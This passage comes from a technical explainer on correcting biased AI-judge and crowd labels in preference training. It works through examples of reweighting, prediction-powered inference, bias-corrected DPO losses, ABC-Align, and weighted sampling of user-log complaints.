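The target set limits how good the weights can be. If its annotators preferred long answers, the method would give more weight to votes for long answers, and results on a held-out test from the same source would improve. The method can also overfit the target pairs. When Driss and colleagues trained on all the human votes with Expert as the target, the test loss improved over the first few updates and then got worse.

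A developer also has to decide how many trusted pairs to use as the target set. The researchers compared training directly on all the available STEM pairs, using them all as the target, and using only 250 as the target while training on the rest. The last option did best at every budget they tried. Because the weights are tuned to the target pairs, the developer needs a separate set to serve as a fixed baseline.

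The calculation takes a lot of compute, but a developer may not have to repeat it. The researchers also learned a simple rule that predicts a pair's weight from numerical representations of its text. They learned it on a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, then applied it to models with up to 7 billion parameters and to votes they hadn't used to learn it. It beat equal weights in every case. The rule might still fail on prompts written after it was learned, which these tests did not cover.

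Four of the seven researchers, including co-lead author Evan Frick, list Arena as an affiliation. Arena also supplied the flagged votes, and it benefits if its votes are good training data. But the main datasets are public, which makes the results easier to check, and the weak result for unweighted votes on STEM questions is unfavorable to Arena.

### Subtracting a judge's average bias

Weights reduce the influence of harmful labels. Another approach measures the judge's bias on pairs that people have also labelled, then subtracts it. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer style A to style B. A judge prefers A in 62% of 100,000 pairs. On a random 1,000 of them, which people have also labelled, the judge prefers A 61% of the time and people do so 54% of the time. The judge therefore favours A by 7 points, and the corrected figure is

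62% − (61% − 54%) = 55%.

This method, known as prediction-powered inference, removes the bias on average, but it can be less precise than ignoring the judge. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 doubly labelled pairs. If the judge and the people disagree on 30% of them, the standard error of the corrected figure is

√((0.30 − 0.07²) / 1,000),

or 1.7 percentage points. The human labels alone have a standard error of √(0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000), or 1.6 points, so the 100,000 judge labels have made the estimate slightly worse. With disagreement on 15% of pairs, the standard error falls to 1.2 points, and the 1,000 human labels are worth about 1,700. The break-even point in this example is 25% disagreement. Gemini and the Arena voters disagreed on 32%.

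A partial correction is safer. It starts from the human figure and adds only a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's two figures:

54% + λ(62% − 61%).

Setting λ to 1 gives the full correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With 30% disagreement, the best value is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 54.4% with a standard error of 1.4 points. More judge labels would hardly reduce the standard error, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

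Correcting for the average bias can also hide biases that differ between tasks. If the judge overrates style A by 15 points in casual conversation and underrates it by 1 point in programming, and the two tasks are equally common, the average bias is 7 points. Subtracting 7 everywhere leaves an error of 8 points in each task, in opposite directions. The developer can correct each task separately, but then needs enough human labels for each.

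### Correcting the loss during training

Training a model involves many such averages, because the loss is itself an average over pairs. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the full correction to the DPO loss:

corrected loss = judge loss on the large set − (judge loss − human loss on the doubly labelled set).

The *judge loss* is the average loss when the judge's labels are treated as correct, and the *human loss* is the same average with people's labels. If the doubly labelled answers and the large set came from different models, each doubly labelled pair gets a weight based on how likely the large set's model is to write those two answers. Errors in estimating these weights matter less when the judge and the people rarely disagree.

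For their main tests, Xia and colleagues took datasets with trusted labels, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a judge, and restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. The table shows how often the trained policy's answers beat the starting model's answers for film reviews and a reference answer for the other tasks.

| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | Mixed labels, corrected | All labels correct |
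|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |

The correction made up most of the loss caused by the wrong labels. But those labels were flipped at random, which is easier to correct than a judge's consistent bias. The comparison also leaves out a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with restored labels. That baseline might have done well, because in the style example, a judge that disagreed with people 40% of the time would make the full correction less precise than the human labels alone.

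In a smaller dialogue test, the errors came from a more realistic source, a weak language model acting as the judge. A stronger model stood in for people, and the two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when the stronger model labelled everything. Because the stronger model also decided which answers won, the test shows that the correction moves a policy towards the trusted labeller's preferences, but it does not show whether people would like the results.

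Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, accept some of the judge's bias in return for less random error. At each training step, they calculate three gradients, meaning the directions in which different labels would push the model, and combine them:

update = a × human labels on the small set + b × judge labels on the large set + (1 − a − b) × judge labels on the small set.

With *a* at 1, the judge's bias cancels, and *b* plays the part of λ. With *a* at 0 and *b* at 1, the model learns only from the judge. In general, the update keeps a share 1 − a of the judge's bias. If the large set is big enough, the best value is

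a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where *B* is the size of the judge's bias, *n* is the number of human labels, and *S* is the part of the variance in human labels that the judge's labels cannot explain.

The style example shows when this helps. The judge's bias is 7 points, and with 1,000 human labels the best partial correction has a standard error of 1.4 points. That makes *a* about 0.96, so the method removes nearly all the bias. With only 50 human labels, the standard error would be 6.5 points and *a* would be about 0.54. The typical error, counting both bias and chance, would then be 4.8 points, compared with 6.5 for the best unbiased correction and about 7 for either the judge or the human labels alone. However, the developer doesn't know *B* and has to estimate it from the same few human labels. ABC-Align adjusts *a* and *b* during training instead of fixing them in advance.

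Frankel and colleagues trained the scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the Skywork collection. When 1% of the pairs had trusted labels and 20% of the other labels were flipped, the model was right on 77% of held-out pairs. An unbiased method that adjusts only λ reached 70%, and training on the trusted labels alone reached 64%.

They also tried real reward models as labellers, whose mistakes are less random than flipped labels. The table gives accuracy when 5% of the pairs have trusted labels.

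| Labeller's agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (untrained) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best in every row, while pooling all the labels did worse than using the trusted ones alone once agreement fell to 66%. The last row is hard to explain. An untrained labeller's labels carry no information about preferences, so the method should at best ignore them and match the 66% from trusted labels, yet it reached 71%. It also did better with the labeller that agreed 74% of the time than with the one that agreed 82%. Perhaps the method stabilises training in some other way, or the results vary a lot between runs. The table has no margins of error to help decide between these explanations.

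ABC-Align also did best when the researchers used DPO to train a policy on UltraFeedback. With 5% trusted labels, its accuracy on held-out pairs was 72%, compared with 69% for the unbiased correction. The researchers treated UltraFeedback's original labels as human, although a language model produced them. Neither paper therefore establishes how well these corrections work when people disagree with a consistently biased judge.

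### Choosing what to label from user logs

All these methods need prompts that resemble current use, and user logs are the obvious source. The developer can take a prompt and its answer from a log, have the current policy write a second answer, and send the pair to people or a judge for comparison. A complaint or a retry then affects which conversations get labeled but not the label itself, since a user may click retry out of impatience rather than because the answer was bad.

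Complaints are an efficient way to find failures. If 10% of answers are bad, and users complain about 20% of bad answers and 1% of good ones, then 69% of the answers that draw complaints are bad. An annotator who reads 100 of those answers will find about 69 failures, compared with about 10 in a random sample of 100.

Sampling only the answers that users complained about distorts the training data even when every label is right. Suppose the policy gives 10,000 long answers, of which 1,000 are too long and 9,000 are the right length. With the same complaint rates, users complain about 200 of the answers that are too long and 90 of the others. Annotators compare each of these 290 answers with a shorter version, and prefer the shorter one only when the original was too long. The shorter version wins 69% of the comparisons, although it would win only 10% in a random sample. A reward model that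 learned a single score for brevity would give the shorter answer an advantage of 0.80 instead of the correct −2.20. The policy would then learn to shorten answers that most users were happy with.

The logged answer loses most of these comparisons, which creates a second distortion. The reward model may learn to give lower scores to anything typical of the deployed policy, such as its usual opening phrase, whether or not users mind it.

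The developer can prevent both by also sampling ordinary conversations and recording each conversation's chance of selection. In the example, the developer could label all 290 answers that drew complaints and a random 1% of the other 9,710. The random sample would contain about 8 answers that were too long and 89 that were not. Each answer in this sample counts 100 times in training, to make up for the 1% sampling rate, while each answer that drew a complaint counts once. The weighted totals are about 200 + 800 answers that were too long and 90 + 8,910 that were not, which matches the true rate of 10% too long.

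These selection rates are known exactly because the developer set them, unlike the chance that a satisfied user copies an answer. The estimate is still rough when it depends on 8 heavily weighted answers. By chance alone, the estimated share of overlong answers would typically be off by about 3 points. Labelling 5% of the ordinary conversations instead of 1% would reduce this error to a little over 1 point.

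People should label most of the failures found this way, because a judge may prefer a polished answer to one that fixes the error, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found. If the judge is confident about such pairs, routing by confidence would not send them to annotators. A developer can instead send every sampled complaint to a person, with the user's message, and let the judge label more of the ordinary traffic.
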